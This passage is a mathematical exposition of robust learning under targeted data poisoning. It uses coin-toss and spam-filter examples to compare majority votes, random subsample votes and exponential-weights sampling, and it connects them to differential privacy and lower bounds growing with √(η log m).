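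The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues combines the two steps. With a budget of η' plus a term of order √(log n / n), the adversary can force an error of at least twice the best error, plus a constant times η', minus a term of order 1/n. They also constructed a deterministic learner whose attacked error is at most a constant multiple of the best error plus a term proportional to η. Deterministic learning is therefore reasonable when some hypothesis is nearly perfect. For a nearly fair coin, however, the best error is close to one half, and a bound of twice that or more guarantees almost nothing. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a randomised learner could do better in such cases, and Chornomaz and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can.

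### Voting over a random subsample

The majority vote failed because 100 changes can overturn almost any lead that a fair coin produces in 10,000 tosses. If the learner instead votes over fewer tosses, picked at random after the adversary has finished, its probability of predicting heads changes more gradually. It should use about 1/η tosses. For η = 1 per cent, the learner draws k = 101 tosses from the sample, with replacement, and predicts the majority among them. An odd k avoids ties.

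The adversary altered 1 per cent of the sample, so about one of the 101 draws will be an altered toss. That is rarely enough to reverse the vote, because the number of ones among 101 fair tosses has a standard deviation of about 5, so the adversary would typically need around five altered draws. In general, reversing a vote of 1/η tosses takes on the order of √(1/η) changes, while the expected number of altered draws is one.

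The exact effect is easy to calculate. Let u be the fraction of ones in the sample the learner receives, and f(u) the probability that the vote comes out as 1. If u rises by a tiny amount, each of the k draws becomes slightly more likely to be a one, and this matters only when the other k − 1 draws are evenly split. The slope of f is therefore

k × P( the other k − 1 draws split evenly ).

An even split is most likely at u = 1/2, where 100 draws split 50 to 50 with probability 0.080. The slope is largest there, at 8.04. The adversary can move u by at most 0.01, so it can change the probability of predicting 1 by at most about 8 percentage points. For general k the largest slope is about √(2k/π), so with k = 1/η the adversary can change this probability by at most about 0.8√η.

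Using only 101 of the 10,000 tosses adds some error even when nobody tampers, because a short vote sometimes picks the less likely side. If p = 1/2 + g, a wrong vote raises the chance of error by 2g. Wrong votes are common only when g is small, and then each one adds little error. With the normal approximation, the average loss is at most 0.17/√k, or 1.7 percentage points for k = 101 draws. This loss and the loss from tampering are both of order √η, so their sum is too.

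The table compares the two learners' approximate error rates, in per cent, for n = 10,000 and η = 1 per cent.

| Bias p | Better filter | Majority of all 10,000, under attack | Majority of 101 random draws, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 98 | 58 |
| 51 | 49 | 75 | 58 |
| 52 | 48 | 49 | 57 |
| 56 | 44 | 44 | 49 |
| 65 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Randomising has a worst excess error of about 9 points, against 48 for the full vote, but it gives the company extra error whenever the coin is a few points away from fair, where the full vote would have been safe. With a million tosses and the same 1 per cent budget, the adversary can make the full vote fail almost every time on any coin between about 49 and 51 per cent, while the last column of the table barely changes.

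The choice of exactly 1/η draws is not critical. The two losses together are at most about

0.8 η√k + 0.17/√k,

and any k proportional to 1/η makes this sum of order √η. For η = 1 per cent it is smallest near k = 21, where it is 7.4 points. Gao and colleagues had used a subsample of about √(1/η) examples for a different purpose. They assumed that some hypothesis is perfect and that the adversary's share of the data vanishes as the sample grows, and they wanted a subsample small enough to contain no altered examples in most cases. A vote of 101 tosses does not meet that condition, since it includes at least one altered toss about 64 per cent of the time. It relies on its margin instead. If the adversary controls 1 toss in 10,000, a vote of √(1/η) = 100 tosses has an excess error of up to about 1.8 points, nearly all of it from the shortness of the vote. A vote of 10,000 draws reduces this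 to about 1 point.

Randomising helps the learner far more here than against an untargeted adversary. Blanc found that randomised hypotheses could at best halve the optimal error in the untargeted models. In the coin game, they take the learner from almost always failing to doing only slightly worse than a guess. But this protection comes from the margin of a vote on a single question. A general learner trained on 101 examples may change its output when only one of them changes. For longer lists of hypotheses, Chornomaz and colleagues use exponential weights instead.

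### Why no learner can beat order √η

A learner could reduce the adversary's influence further by making its prediction change even more slowly as the fraction of ones rises. But it would then predict the less likely side of clearly biased coins more often, which would make it less accurate on them. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that, because of this trade-off, every learner, randomised or not, has an excess error of order √η on some coin. The proof is short for a single coin.

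Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p, averaged over the tosses and over its own random numbers. The adversary uses the disguise from before. If the last toss is a 1, it makes the sample look like tosses of a coin with bias p − η. If the last toss is a 0, it makes the sample look like tosses of a coin with bias p + η. The learner errs in the first case with probability 1 − F(p − η) and in the second with probability F(p + η). For p = 1/2 + g with g ≥ 0, the best error is 1 − p, so the excess error is

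p(1 − F(p − η)) + (1 − p)F(p + η) − (1 − p)

= ½ [F(p + η) − F(p − η)] + g [2 − F(p + η) − F(p − η)].

The second term cannot be negative, because probabilities are at most 1. The excess error is therefore at least half the jump in F between p − η and p + η. By symmetry, the same is true when p is below 1/2.

Now take η = 1 per cent and the seven coins with biases 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. The first jump runs from 0.43 to 0.45, the second from 0.45 to 0.47, and so on, so the seven jumps together cover the window from 0.43 to 0.57 without gaps. Let c be the learner's largest excess error on these seven coins and on the two at the ends of the window. Each jump is at most 2c, which gives

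F(0.57) − F(0.43) ≤ 14c.

At the ends of the window the adversary does nothing, and the learner pays only for its own hesitation. On the coin with bias 0.57, predicting 0 instead of 1 raises the chance of error by 0.14, so the excess error is 0.14 × (1 − F(0.57)). This is at most c, and therefore F(0.57) ≥ 1 − c/0.14. In the same way, F(0.43) ≤ c/0.14. Putting the three inequalities together,

1 − 2c/0.14 ≤ 14c,

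which means that c is at least 0.035. Whatever the learner does, it has an excess error of at least 3.5 points on one of the nine coins.

For a general budget, let the window reach a distance w on either side of 1/2. The same argument gives c ≥ 1/(1/w + 2w/η). Widening the window lets F climb more slowly, but randomising at its ends then adds more error. The bound is strongest at w = √(η/2), where it is about 0.35√η. A window whose width is of order √η contains about 1/√η steps of width 2η, so if F climbs from near 0 to near 1 across the window, it must rise by an amount of order √η in at least one step.

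The disguise needs ηn changes on average, so in some samples it would exceed the budget. The adversary can make this unlikely by shifting the bias by only η/2. With 10,000 tosses, it then expects to make 50 changes and is allowed 100, and the chance of needing more than 100 is less than 1 in 10 million. This weaker attack still forces an excess error of about 2.5 points. In longer samples, a smaller reduction in the shift is enough, and the bound approaches 3.5 points. If n is only a few times 1/η, reducing the shift no longer reliably keeps the attack within budget, but ordinary sampling error is then already of order √η.

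The lower bound uses the same nine coins for every sample size n. For each n, at least one of them gives the learner an excess error of this order, so some single coin must do so for infinitely many n. Under targeted poisoning, the learner's excess error on that coin therefore does not go to zero, whereas without an adversary the majority vote's excess error goes to zero on any fixed coin. Chornomaz and colleagues stress that the coins are fixed because lower bounds in learning theory usually choose a new distribution for each sample size. For larger classes they use many such coins at once, which makes the bound grow with the VC dimension.

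### When the adversary sees the random numbers

The subsample vote as described depends on private randomness. If the adversary knew in advance which 101 tosses the learner would draw, it could always decide the result by changing 51 of them, well within its budget of 100.

The learner can avoid this by using the single random number r that we used earlier to repair the bound relating attacked error to stability. Let P(S) be the probability that the vote is 1 when the training sample is S. The learner can compute P(S) from the fraction of ones, and it predicts 1 if r ≤ P(S). The adversary can now be allowed to see r.

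Suppose the last toss is a 1, so that the adversary wants the learner to predict 0. It needs an allowed sample S' with P(S') < r. The best candidate is the sample that makes P(S') as small as possible, and if that one does not work, no other will. The adversary would choose this sample without knowing r, so seeing r does not help. In symbols, averaging over r,

average of [ max over S' of 1{r > P(S')} ] = 1 − min over S' of P(S') = max over S' of [ 1 − P(S') ],

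where 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The left side is the error probability under public randomness, and the right side is the error probability under private randomness. If the last toss is a 0, the adversary instead chooses the sample with the largest P(S'), again for every r.

For example, suppose the clean sample contains 5,000 ones. The adversary can change this to anything between 4,900 and 5,100, so it can choose any P(S') between about 0.42 and 0.58. If r is below 0.42, the learner predicts 1 whatever the adversary does, and if r is above 0.58, it predicts 0. The adversary controls the prediction only for the 16 per cent of values of r in between. For the remaining 84 per cent, the prediction is right half the time, so the total error is 16 + 42 = 58 per cent, as in the table.

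Chornomaz and colleagues use the same argument to convert any learner that is robust with private randomness into one that is equally robust with public randomness. For the coin, P(S) has a simple formula. For other learners, we may need to estimate it by running the learner many times. If those runs also use random numbers the adversary can see, there must be enough runs that the adversary cannot exploit the particular numbers drawn.

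### Why visible randomness is not the same as no randomness

This seems to contradict the result about deterministic learners. Once r is visible, the learner follows a deterministic rule, and the adversary can force any such rule to fail on almost every attempt.

Randomising helps, even though the adversary can defeat the rule for any fixed r, because the adversary has to choose the coin before the learner draws r. For a fixed r, the learner predicts 1 when the sample contains at least a certain number of ones, which is about 5,000 at r = 0.5 and about 5,500 at r = 0.84. A fair coin defeats the first rule, and a coin with bias 0.55 defeats the second. If the adversary has chosen a fair coin and r turns out to be 0.84, it needs about 500 changes to make the learner predict 1, and it has only 100. It can exploit the rule only when the threshold falls close to the coin it chose. A deterministic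 learner has one threshold, which the adversary knows when it picks the coin.

The guarantee would therefore fail if the adversary could choose p after seeing r. The company could publish r and still be protected against someone who tampers with 1 per cent of its mail, but not against someone who can also influence the ordinary mail in response to r.

The guarantee is also an average over r. If the company draws r once and keeps it, with a fair coin it has roughly a 16 per cent chance of installing a rule that fails on nearly every attacked message. Otherwise, the rule errs about half the time. Drawing a fresh r for each message leaves the average error rate at 58 per cent but spreads the risk evenly over the messages.

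### The cost of the threshold rule

With one newsletter and two filters, the threshold rule always gives the same answer as one of the filters, so the learner remains proper, but it may not with more than one kind of message. Suppose again that filter A blocks invoices from new suppliers and filter B blocks newsletters, each with an error of 12 per cent. A learner that privately tosses a fair coin to choose between them always installs a member of H, and it blocks each kind of message with probability 1/2. If it instead uses the threshold rule with the same r for both kinds, it blocks both when r ≤ 1/2 and neither when r > 1/2, so the resulting filter is never A or B. The average error is still 12 per cent, but one of the two resulting filters errs on 22 per cent of mail and the other on 2 per cent.

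Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off when some hypothesis is perfect and the adversary's share of the data shrinks to zero. Their subsampling learner is proper if the learner it trains is proper, but it works only if the adversary can't see its random numbers. To withstand an adversary who can see them, they used a majority vote of several trained hypotheses, which may lie outside H. Neither construction proves that a proper learner must hide its random numbers. A company that needs its final filter to come from the list, perhaps because someone must inspect or approve each candidate, can keep the private version and protect the random numbers as it would a password.

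## Choosing among m hypotheses with exponential weights

Chornomaz and colleagues point out that running ERM on k examples drawn at random from the sample does not protect a general class from poisoning, because ERM lacks the margin of a majority vote. This method is the natural extension of the subsample vote to a longer list of hypotheses.

Suppose the company receives 1,023 different newsletters, all legitimate and equally common. H contains one filter that lets everything through and 1,023 filters that each block exactly one newsletter, so m is again 1,024. The sample now has a million messages, and the adversary may replace 1,000 of them (0.1 per cent). Each newsletter appears about 978 times. To get one newsletter blocked, the adversary replaces nearly all of its copies with copies labelled spam.

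The learner picks k = 1/η = 1,000 messages at random and runs ERM on them, breaking ties in favour of letting everything through. If the subsample includes at least one altered copy, the filter that blocks this newsletter makes no mistakes on it, and every other filter makes at least one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. The learner therefore errs on 63 per cent of test messages, although H contains a perfect filter.

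A smaller subsample would contain altered messages less often, but the learner would be less accurate when labels are noisy. Two of the filters disagree on any given newsletter, so the same list of filters includes the coin game as a special case, where a vote of k tosses can lose 0.17/√k even without an adversary. So for every k, this learner's worst excess error is at least of order kη and at least of order 1/√k. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when k is about η^(−2/3), where both are of order η^(1/3). For a budget of one in a million, η^(1/3) is 1 per cent and √η is 0.1 per cent.

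An upper bound with the same dependence on η holds for every finite class. ERM's average clean loss on k examples is at most √(log m / (2k)), and the k examples include an altered one with probability at most kη. Choosing k to minimize the sum of these two terms gives a bound of about 1.5 (η log m)^(1/3), or 29 percentage points for the million messages and 1,024 filters.

Dagan and Feldman (2020), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, found the same gap when they studied how many examples a stable learner needs. The learner must reach an excess error of α, and its prediction probabilities may change by at most γ when one example changes. For a class of VC dimension d, training on a random subset takes about d/(γα²) examples, while a method based on exponential weights takes about d/(γα) + d/α². An adversary who alters ηn of the n training examples can change a prediction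 probability by up to ηnγ. Setting this equal to α gives α = (ηd)^(1/3) for the random subset and √(ηd) for exponential weights, up to logarithmic factors.

### The sampler

Exponential weights uses the whole sample but does not insist on the best rule. It draws one rule at random, with probabilities

P(h) = exp(−t L_S(h)) / W,

where W is the sum of exp(−t L_S(h)) over all m rules, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number t sets how strongly the draw favours low training error. At t = 0 every rule is equally likely and the data have no influence. As t grows, the draw approaches ERM. In between, lowering a rule's training error by 1/t makes it e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely relative to the others.

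Chornomaz and colleagues came to this sampler by asking what probabilities the subsample vote gives to the two rules in the coin game. These probabilities are roughly proportional to exp(−c · squared error), where c is a constant. Replacing the squared error with the plain training error simplifies the analysis and works for any number of rules.

In the newsletter example with t = 83, the filter that blocks the target newsletter has a probability of 0.098 per cent on the clean sample and 0.115 per cent after the adversary relabels every copy of that newsletter. The attack that made ERM on a subsample fail 63 per cent of the time has almost no effect here, because the other 1,023 filters become only slightly worse by comparison and still have nearly all the probability.

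### How much accuracy the draw gives up

The average training error of the rule drawn is at most

(lowest training error in H) + (log m)/t.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix the sample, and let E stand for an average over the draw. Jensen's inequality gives

exp(t E[L_S(h)]) ≤ E[exp(t L_S(h))].

The right side is the sum over all rules of P(h) exp(t L_S(h)). In each term the two exponentials cancel, which leaves 1/W, so the sum is m/W. Since W includes the weight of the best rule, it is at least exp(−t × lowest training error). Therefore

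exp(t E[L_S(h)]) ≤ m exp(t × lowest training error),

and taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the result.

With m = 1,024 and t = 83, the sampler's average training error exceeds ERM's by at most 8.3 percentage points, and the actual gap can be a large part of that. Suppose one filter is perfect on the sample and each of the other 1,023 errs on 6.5 per cent of it. The sampler is about 220 times less likely to pick any given one of these than the perfect filter, but there are so many of them that it picks the perfect filter only 18 per cent of the time. Its average training error is then 5.3 per cent, while ERM's is zero.

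Exponential weights rarely select a rule whose training error is far above the minimum. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) used the fact that a rule whose training error is b above the minimum has probability at most exp(−tb). With m rules, the chance of drawing any rule at least that bad is therefore at most m exp(−tb). For the 1,024 filters, the selected filter's training error exceeds the minimum by more than 13.9 points at most 1 per cent of the time.

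It remains to get from training error to errors on new mail. The population error of the rule drawn exceeds its training error by at most G, the largest such gap in H, and G averages at most √(log m / (2n)). The lowest training error in H averages at most the population error of the best rule. The clean excess error is therefore at most

(log m)/t + √(log m / (2n)).

Chornomaz and colleagues use a simpler estimate of the sampling term, 4√(log 2m / n). For a million messages, it is 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 points for the sharper version.

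### How far an adversary can move the draw

Replacing a fraction η of the sample changes every rule's training error by at most η. Each weight exp(−t L_S(h)) therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(tη). W is a sum of these weights, so it changes by a factor of at most exp(tη) too. The probability of a rule is its weight divided by W. In the worst case the weight rises while W falls, and so

exp(−2tη) P'(h) ≤ P(h) ≤ exp(2tη) P'(h),

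where P and P' are the probabilities for the clean and the altered sample.

The number of rules does not appear in this inequality. It matters only because a longer list needs a larger t to keep the loss of accuracy, (log m)/t, the same, and a larger t makes the draw easier to move. Chornomaz and colleagues balance the two effects with t = √(log m / η) and prove

stability λ ≤ 4√(η log m),

clean excess ≤ √(η log m) + 4√(log 2m / n).

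Excess error under attack is at most the sum of the two, 5√(η log m) + 4√(log 2m / n).

Their proof gives a loose stability bound. They sum |P(h) − P'(h)| over all rules, which counts probability twice when it moves from one rule to another. They then bound this sum by 2(1 − exp(−2tη)), and hence by 4tη. The standard bound on total variation distance, for two distributions whose probabilities are within a factor of e^a of each other, is a quarter of that.

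Take any event to which they give probabilities p and q, with p ≥ q, and let v = p − q. Since q ≥ e^(−a) p, we have v ≤ (1 − e^(−a)) p. The same reasoning applied to the opposite event gives v ≤ (1 − e^(−a))(1 − q). Adding the two inequalities gives

2v ≤ (1 − e^(−a))(1 + v),

and solving for v,

v ≤ (1 − e^(−a)) / (1 + e^(−a)) ≤ a/2.

Here a = 2tη, so no prediction probability changes by more than tη. With the same t = √(log m / η) as before, the stability term falls from 4√(η log m) to √(η log m), and the part of the bound that depends on η falls from 5√(η log m) to 2√(η log m). This t also minimizes this version of the bound, because it makes (log m)/t and tη equal.

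### A further factor of two from the odds

The bound a/2 holds for any learner whose probabilities satisfy the ratio condition. Exponential weights has more structure, and using it halves the stability term again. Consider the odds that the sampler answers 1 on a test message x:

(total weight of the rules that answer 1) / (total weight of the rules that answer 0).

W cancels in the odds of answering 1. The adversary can raise the numerator by a factor of at most exp(tη) and lower the denominator by at most the same factor, so the log-odds change by at most 2tη. A probability changes at most one quarter as fast as its log-odds, and reaches that rate only at even odds. The probability of answering 1 therefore changes by at most tη/2.

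This bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose filters A and B from the earlier near-tie example are the only two on the list and have equal training errors. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 per cent can open a gap of 0.2 percentage points between them. With t = 83, that raises the probability of choosing B from 50 to 54.2 per cent, a change of tη/2. ERM would have switched completely from one filter to the other.

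Privacy results use the same cancellation. Jinshuo (2020) advises measuring how much a change in the data can shift candidates' scores relative to one another, rather than how much it can shift any one score. For example, if an adversary replaces a message that every filter gets right with one that every filter gets wrong, all training errors rise by 1/n, all weights shrink by the same factor, and no probability changes. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* calls this property "bounded range". The property reduces the usual bound on a related measure, concentrated differential privacy, from ε²/2 to ε²/8.

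If the stability term is tη/2, setting t = √(log m / η) gives an η-dependent total of 1.5√(η log m). Increasing t to √(2 log m / η) lowers the total slightly, to √(2η log m) ≈ 1.41√(η log m).

### The bounds in numbers

For 1,024 filters, a million messages and η = 0.1 per cent, log m is 6.93 and √(η log m) is 0.083. The original bound on excess error is 5 × 0.083 + 0.011 = 0.43, where 0.011 is the sampling term. The standard bound on total variation reduces this to 2 × 0.083 + 0.011 = 0.18. The table gives the bounds in percentage points for three budgets, with t = √(log m / η) and the same sampling term.

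| Budget η | t | Chornomaz and colleagues | Stability at most tη | Stability at most tη/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 263 | 14 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 83 | 43 | 18 | 14 |
| 1% | 26 | 133 | 54 | 41 |

Excess error cannot exceed 100 points, so the original bound guarantees nothing in the last row. A stricter test is whether a bound beats guessing. A learner that ignores its data and tosses a coin for every message errs half the time, so its excess error is at most 50 points. Without the sampling term, the original bound is below 50 points only if η log m is less than 0.01. For the bound 2√(η log m), the limit is 1/16. With 1,024 filters, these limits allow budgets of up to 0.14 per cent and 0.9 per cent respectively.

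The constants have an even larger effect on how long the list can be. At η = 0.1 per cent, the original bound is no better than a coin toss once the list has about 22,000 rules. The bound 2√(η log m) covers the same attacks and differs only in the analysis, but it is still better than a coin toss for a list of 10^27 rules.

We can also calculate the excess error directly for the smallest problem, the coin game with two rules. With a budget of 1 per cent, t is √(log 2 / 0.01), or 8.3. In large samples, the sampler's worst excess error over all coins is about 6.6 points, compared with 9 for the vote of 101 draws. The bound 2√(η log m) is higher, at 16.7 points, because it adds the largest loss of accuracy to the largest effect of tampering, even though these occur on different coins.

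The √η dependence is harder to improve than the constants because, for rich classes, every learner has excess error close to order √(η log m) on some distribution.

### The same proof as a privacy guarantee

An adversary who changes a single example has a budget of 1/n. Putting η = 1/n into the inequality for P and P' shows that one example changes any rule's probability by a factor of at most exp(2t/n). This is the definition of differential privacy with

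ε = 2t/n.

For t = 83 and a million messages, ε is 0.00017. By group privacy, changing ηn messages alters any rule's probability by a factor of at most exp(εηn) = exp(2tη), the same bound as in the direct argument. With 1,000 altered messages, this bound is 1.18.

The privacy guarantee is stronger than necessary for defending against poisoning. It covers the choice of the whole filter, not only its answer on one message, and it holds for every sample, including those that no natural distribution would produce. Dagan and Feldman study a weaker guarantee, private prediction, which limits only how much one training example can affect the answer to a single query. They mention protection against targeted poisoning as one of its uses.

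The sampler comes from auction theory. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2008; first presented in 2007) wanted to set prices from bids without giving bidders a reason to lie. Adding random noise, the usual way to make a number private, works badly for prices. If 100 buyers would each pay up to $10 for a digital product, a price of $10 brings in $1,000, but a price of $10.01 brings in nothing. McSherry and Talwar instead drew the price at random, giving each possible price a weight that grows exponentially with the revenue it would bring. This procedure became known as the exponential mechanism.

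Because one bid hardly affects the probabilities, a bidder has little to gain by misreporting. Group privacy extends this to colluding bidders, a property McSherry and Talwar describe as automatic resilience to coalitions. A coalition that submits false bids to get a better price is much like an adversary who submits false messages to get one newsletter blocked. In both cases the defence is to make the outcome depend only weakly on any small group of reports. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) later extended the method to auctions with several items.

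Kasiviswanathan and colleagues brought the sampler to learning. They scored each rule by minus its number of mistakes, so that a rule's probability is proportional to exp(−(εn/2) L_S(h)). This is the sampler above with t = εn/2. For an excess error of α with failure probability β, they needed a number of examples of order

(log m + log(1/β)) × max( 1/(εα), 1/α² ).

Learning without privacy already takes about log m / α² examples, so privacy adds little to the number needed when ε is at least as large as α. *What Can We Learn Privately?* concludes that, if computing time is ignored, any class learnable from a polynomial number of examples by a learner with a short output is also privately learnable from a polynomial number of examples.

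They also noted that Yoav Freund, Yishay Mansour and Robert Schapire had earlier used the same weights to average classifiers and so reduce errors on new data, and said they knew of no direct connection between the two results. Hedge, a standard method in online learning, uses the same weights. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) introduces a "structural exponential mechanism" for classes that a learner can learn online with a bounded number of mistakes.

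### Privacy and poisoning call for different values of t

For privacy, one usually fixes ε in advance, often around 1, and sets t = εn/2, which grows in proportion to the sample size n. To guard against poisoning of a fixed fraction η of the data, one sets t = √(log m / η), which does not depend on n. With a million messages, t is 500,000 for privacy with ε = 1 but only 83 for 0.1 per cent poisoning.

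Privacy requires hiding one person's message, which gets easier as the sample grows, but an adversary who controls a fixed fraction of the messages controls more of them in a larger sample.

At t = 500,000, the loss of accuracy (log m)/t is about 0.001 percentage points, so the sampler is equivalent to ERM for most practical purposes. It is also nearly as easy to poison. One altered message can change the log-odds of a prediction by 1, enough to raise its probability from 38 to 62 per cent. Ten altered messages can raise it from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a filter trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, even though someone who controls ten messages in a million could succeed in almost every targeted attack on it.

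Changing t in the other direction is safe but reduces accuracy. Setting t = 83 gives far more privacy than the usual standard requires, but can raise training error by up to 8.3 points.

Nikolov's lecture slides, *Exponential Mechanism & Private PAC Learning*, give explicit constants for ordinary privacy, which needs few extra samples by comparison. They treat the realisable case and require n to be at least the larger of 4 log(2m/β)/(εα) and 2 log(2m/β)/α². For 1,024 rules, ε = 1 and α = β = 0.05, the first number is about 850 and the second about 8,500. The second does not depend on ε, so at this accuracy the privacy requirement adds nothing to the sample size.

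### Keeping the filter on the list

The sampler always returns a member of H, so it is a proper learner. Under private randomness it meets the bounds above as is, because the attacked error depends only on the probability of a wrong answer after the adversary's changes, and those changes raise this probability by at most tη/2.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove their stability bound for a different learner, which feeds the sampler's probabilities into the threshold rule with a shared random number r. They need this second learner because λ compares two predictions, and two independent draws can disagree even when the samples are identical. If A and B each have probability 1/2, two draws pick different filters half the time. Both learners have the same probability of error for each sample and test message, so the company can install the filter that the sampler draws.

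Visible random numbers do require a change, and the threshold rule can produce a filter outside H. For a finite class, the company can instead keep a proper learner if it carries out the draw in a particular way. For each rule h, it generates g_h = −log(−log u), with a separate u uniform between 0 and 1. It then picks the rule with the smallest value of

L_S(h) − g_h/t.

The learner gives every filter a random bonus and runs ERM on the adjusted errors. The resulting choice has exactly the probabilities of exponential weights, a fact known as the Gumbel trick. At t = 83 the bonuses have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, while an adversary with a budget of 0.1 per cent can change a training error by at most 0.1 points.

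The bound for private randomness also holds when the adversary sees all the bonuses. Let M1 be the lowest adjusted error among rules that answer 1 on the test message, and M0 the lowest among rules that answer 0. The learner answers 1 if M1 is below M0. Before any tampering, t(M0 − M1) has a logistic distribution centred at the logarithm of the odds of answering 1. The adversary can change this quantity by at most 2tη, so it can overturn a correct answer only when the quantity lies within 2tη of zero. The logistic density is at most 1/4, so this happens with probability at most tη/2. As with the threshold rule, the adversary must choose the distribution of mail before it sees the random numbers.

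### The cost of sampling from a long list

To compute the probabilities directly, the learner needs the training error of every rule, so the computing time grows in proportion to m. For 1,024 filters and a million messages, this means about a billion predictions, which an ordinary computer can make quickly. If the company had 40 yes-or-no tests instead of ten, H would contain 2^40 filters, about a trillion, and the learner would need about 10^18 predictions. The part of the bound that depends on η would only double, because it grows with the square root of log m, and log m would rise from 6.9 to 27.7. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues state that the method does not generally run in polynomial time unless the class has polynomial size.

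ERM can have shortcuts that the sampler lacks. If some spam filter is perfect, the company can find one with no training errors in a single pass through the data by turning on every test that never returns yes on a legitimate message. This is as easy with 40 tests as with ten. But the sampler's probabilities depend on the total weight of all the filters, and the company can't work out the weight of the other trillion from one filter with no errors.

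A common workaround is to approximate the draw with a random walk. The learner starts from any filter and repeatedly proposes to flip one of its switches. It accepts every change that does not raise the training error, and it accepts a change that raises the error by b with probability exp(−tb). If the walk runs long enough, the distribution of the filter it reaches is close to the exponential-weights distribution. If the two distributions are within total variation distance v of each other for every allowed sample, the approximation raises the attacked error by at most v.

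It is hard to know how long to run the walk, because it can stay near its starting point for a very long time when bad filters separate the good ones. At t = 83, it accepts a step that raises the training error by 10 percentage points about once in 4,000 attempts. At t = 500,000, which ordinary privacy allows, it accepts a step that raises the error by even 0.01 percentage points with probability e^(−50). A small t makes it easier for the walk to move between good filters and also makes the learner more stable, but it does not guarantee a fast algorithm for every class.

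A parity rule predicts 1 if an odd number of the yes-or-no features in a chosen set are "yes". Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found a fast private learner for these rules, but it relies on correct labels. Researchers believe that learning parity rules from randomly mislabelled examples is computationally hard, and several cryptographic systems depend on this. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues therefore warn against treating private learning and learning from noisy data as the same problem. Exponential weights can handle both problems for parity rules with a moderate number of examples, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of features d because it has to weigh all 2^d rules.

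## Why the error grows with class size, and what replaces it for infinite classes

Exponential weights loses at most about √(η log m) to an adversary with budget η, so its guarantee weakens as the number of rules, m, grows. For some lists of rules, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With a long list, the learner may have to settle many separate questions from the data, and a targeted adversary can use its whole budget on the one that decides the test case.

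The 1,024 spam filters form such a list. Suppose the company's mail consists of ten equally common newsletters. Each trips exactly one of the ten tests, and no two trip the same test, so the company can block any combination of newsletters by switching tests on and off. Recipients disagree about whether each newsletter is spam, so each newsletter has its own bias, the probability that a copy is labeled "spam". The company is therefore playing ten coin games at once, which Chornomaz and colleagues call the d-coin problem, with d = 10.

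A sample of a million messages contains about 100,000 copies of each newsletter. With a budget of 0.1 per cent, the adversary can change 1,000 messages. It knows which newsletter the learner will have to judge, so it can make all its changes there and alter 1 per cent of that newsletter's copies. Spreading the changes evenly would alter only 0.1 per cent of the copies of each newsletter. In general, the adversary controls about a fraction dη of the relevant examples. Replacing η with dη in the single-coin bound suggests an excess error of order √(dη), or about 3.5 percentage points in this case.

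### What the other newsletters could reveal

This argument has a gap, because the single-coin bound assumes that the learner sees tosses of only one coin. Here the learner sees labels for all ten newsletters, and the adversary has to fix all ten biases before anyone draws the sample. If the adversary gave every newsletter the same bias, a learner that expected this could pool the labels of all one million messages, of which the adversary can change only 0.1 per cent. At that budget the single-coin bound is 1.1 points.

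Giving the newsletters different biases is not enough, because a learner might be designed to recognise the adversary's pattern. Searching for a bad bias for each newsletter in turn can also fail, because the learner's prediction for the first newsletter may depend on the labels of the second. Changing the second newsletter's bias can then undo the damage on the first.

Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by drawing the ten biases independently from a distribution that is hard, on average, for every learner. The nine coins from the single-coin proof provide such a distribution. Seven have biases from 0.44 to 0.56 in steps of 0.02, and the two end coins have biases of 0.43 and 0.57. The adversary picks one of the seven middle coins at random with probability 1/2, and one of the two end coins at random otherwise.

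As before, let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 on clean tosses of a coin with bias p, and let Δ = F(0.57) − F(0.43). The excess errors on the seven middle coins add up to at least Δ/2, so they average at least Δ/14. The excess errors on the end coins average 0.07(1 − Δ). The overall average is therefore at least

½ × Δ/14 + ½ × 0.07(1 − Δ) ≈ 0.035 + 0.0007Δ,

which is about 3.5 points whatever the learner does. If F climbs steeply across the window, the learner loses more on the middle coins, and if F climbs gently, it loses more on the end coins. With these probabilities the two effects almost exactly cancel.

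Now let the adversary draw a separate bias for each of the ten newsletters. The labels of the other nine carry no information about the bias of the newsletter in the test case, so they are equivalent to random numbers that the learner could have generated itself. Averaging over them leaves an ordinary randomised learner for one coin. The calculation above therefore applies, and the learner's excess error, averaged over newsletters and biases, is at least 3.5 points. For at least one set of ten biases, the excess error averaged over newsletters must be at least this large, and the adversary chooses that set at the start.

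As in the single-coin game, keeping the disguise within the budget reduces this to about 2.5 points. The theorem of Chornomaz and colleagues has a smaller constant but covers every class of VC dimension d, since any such class can label some d points in every possible way. If η < 1/d and

n ≥ (6/η) log(64/√(dη)),

then for every randomised learner there is a distribution on which its excess error is at least √(dη)/36. For the ten newsletters this is 0.28 points, and the condition on n requires about 39,000 messages. In smaller samples, ordinary sampling error is already of order √(d/n), which is as large as √(dη) apart from a logarithmic factor.

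### What this means for a list of m rules

A class of m rules can contain all 2^d labellings of d points whenever 2^d ≤ m, so d can be as large as log2 m rounded down. Some class of size m therefore forces an excess error of order √(η log m). Exponential weights achieves this rate for every class of size m, so the rate is optimal up to a constant. When m is a power of two, η is small and the sample is very large, the lower bound is about 0.42√(η log m) and the upper bound is 1.41√(η log m). For the 1,024 filters at a budget of 0.1 per cent, the bounds are about 3.5 and 11.8 percentage points.

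The lower bound is for the worst class of each size, and other classes of the same size can be much easier to learn. For example, the 1,024 filters that differ only in the cutoff for one spam score have d = 1, so the theorem guarantees the adversary only an excess error of order √η, without the factor √(log m).

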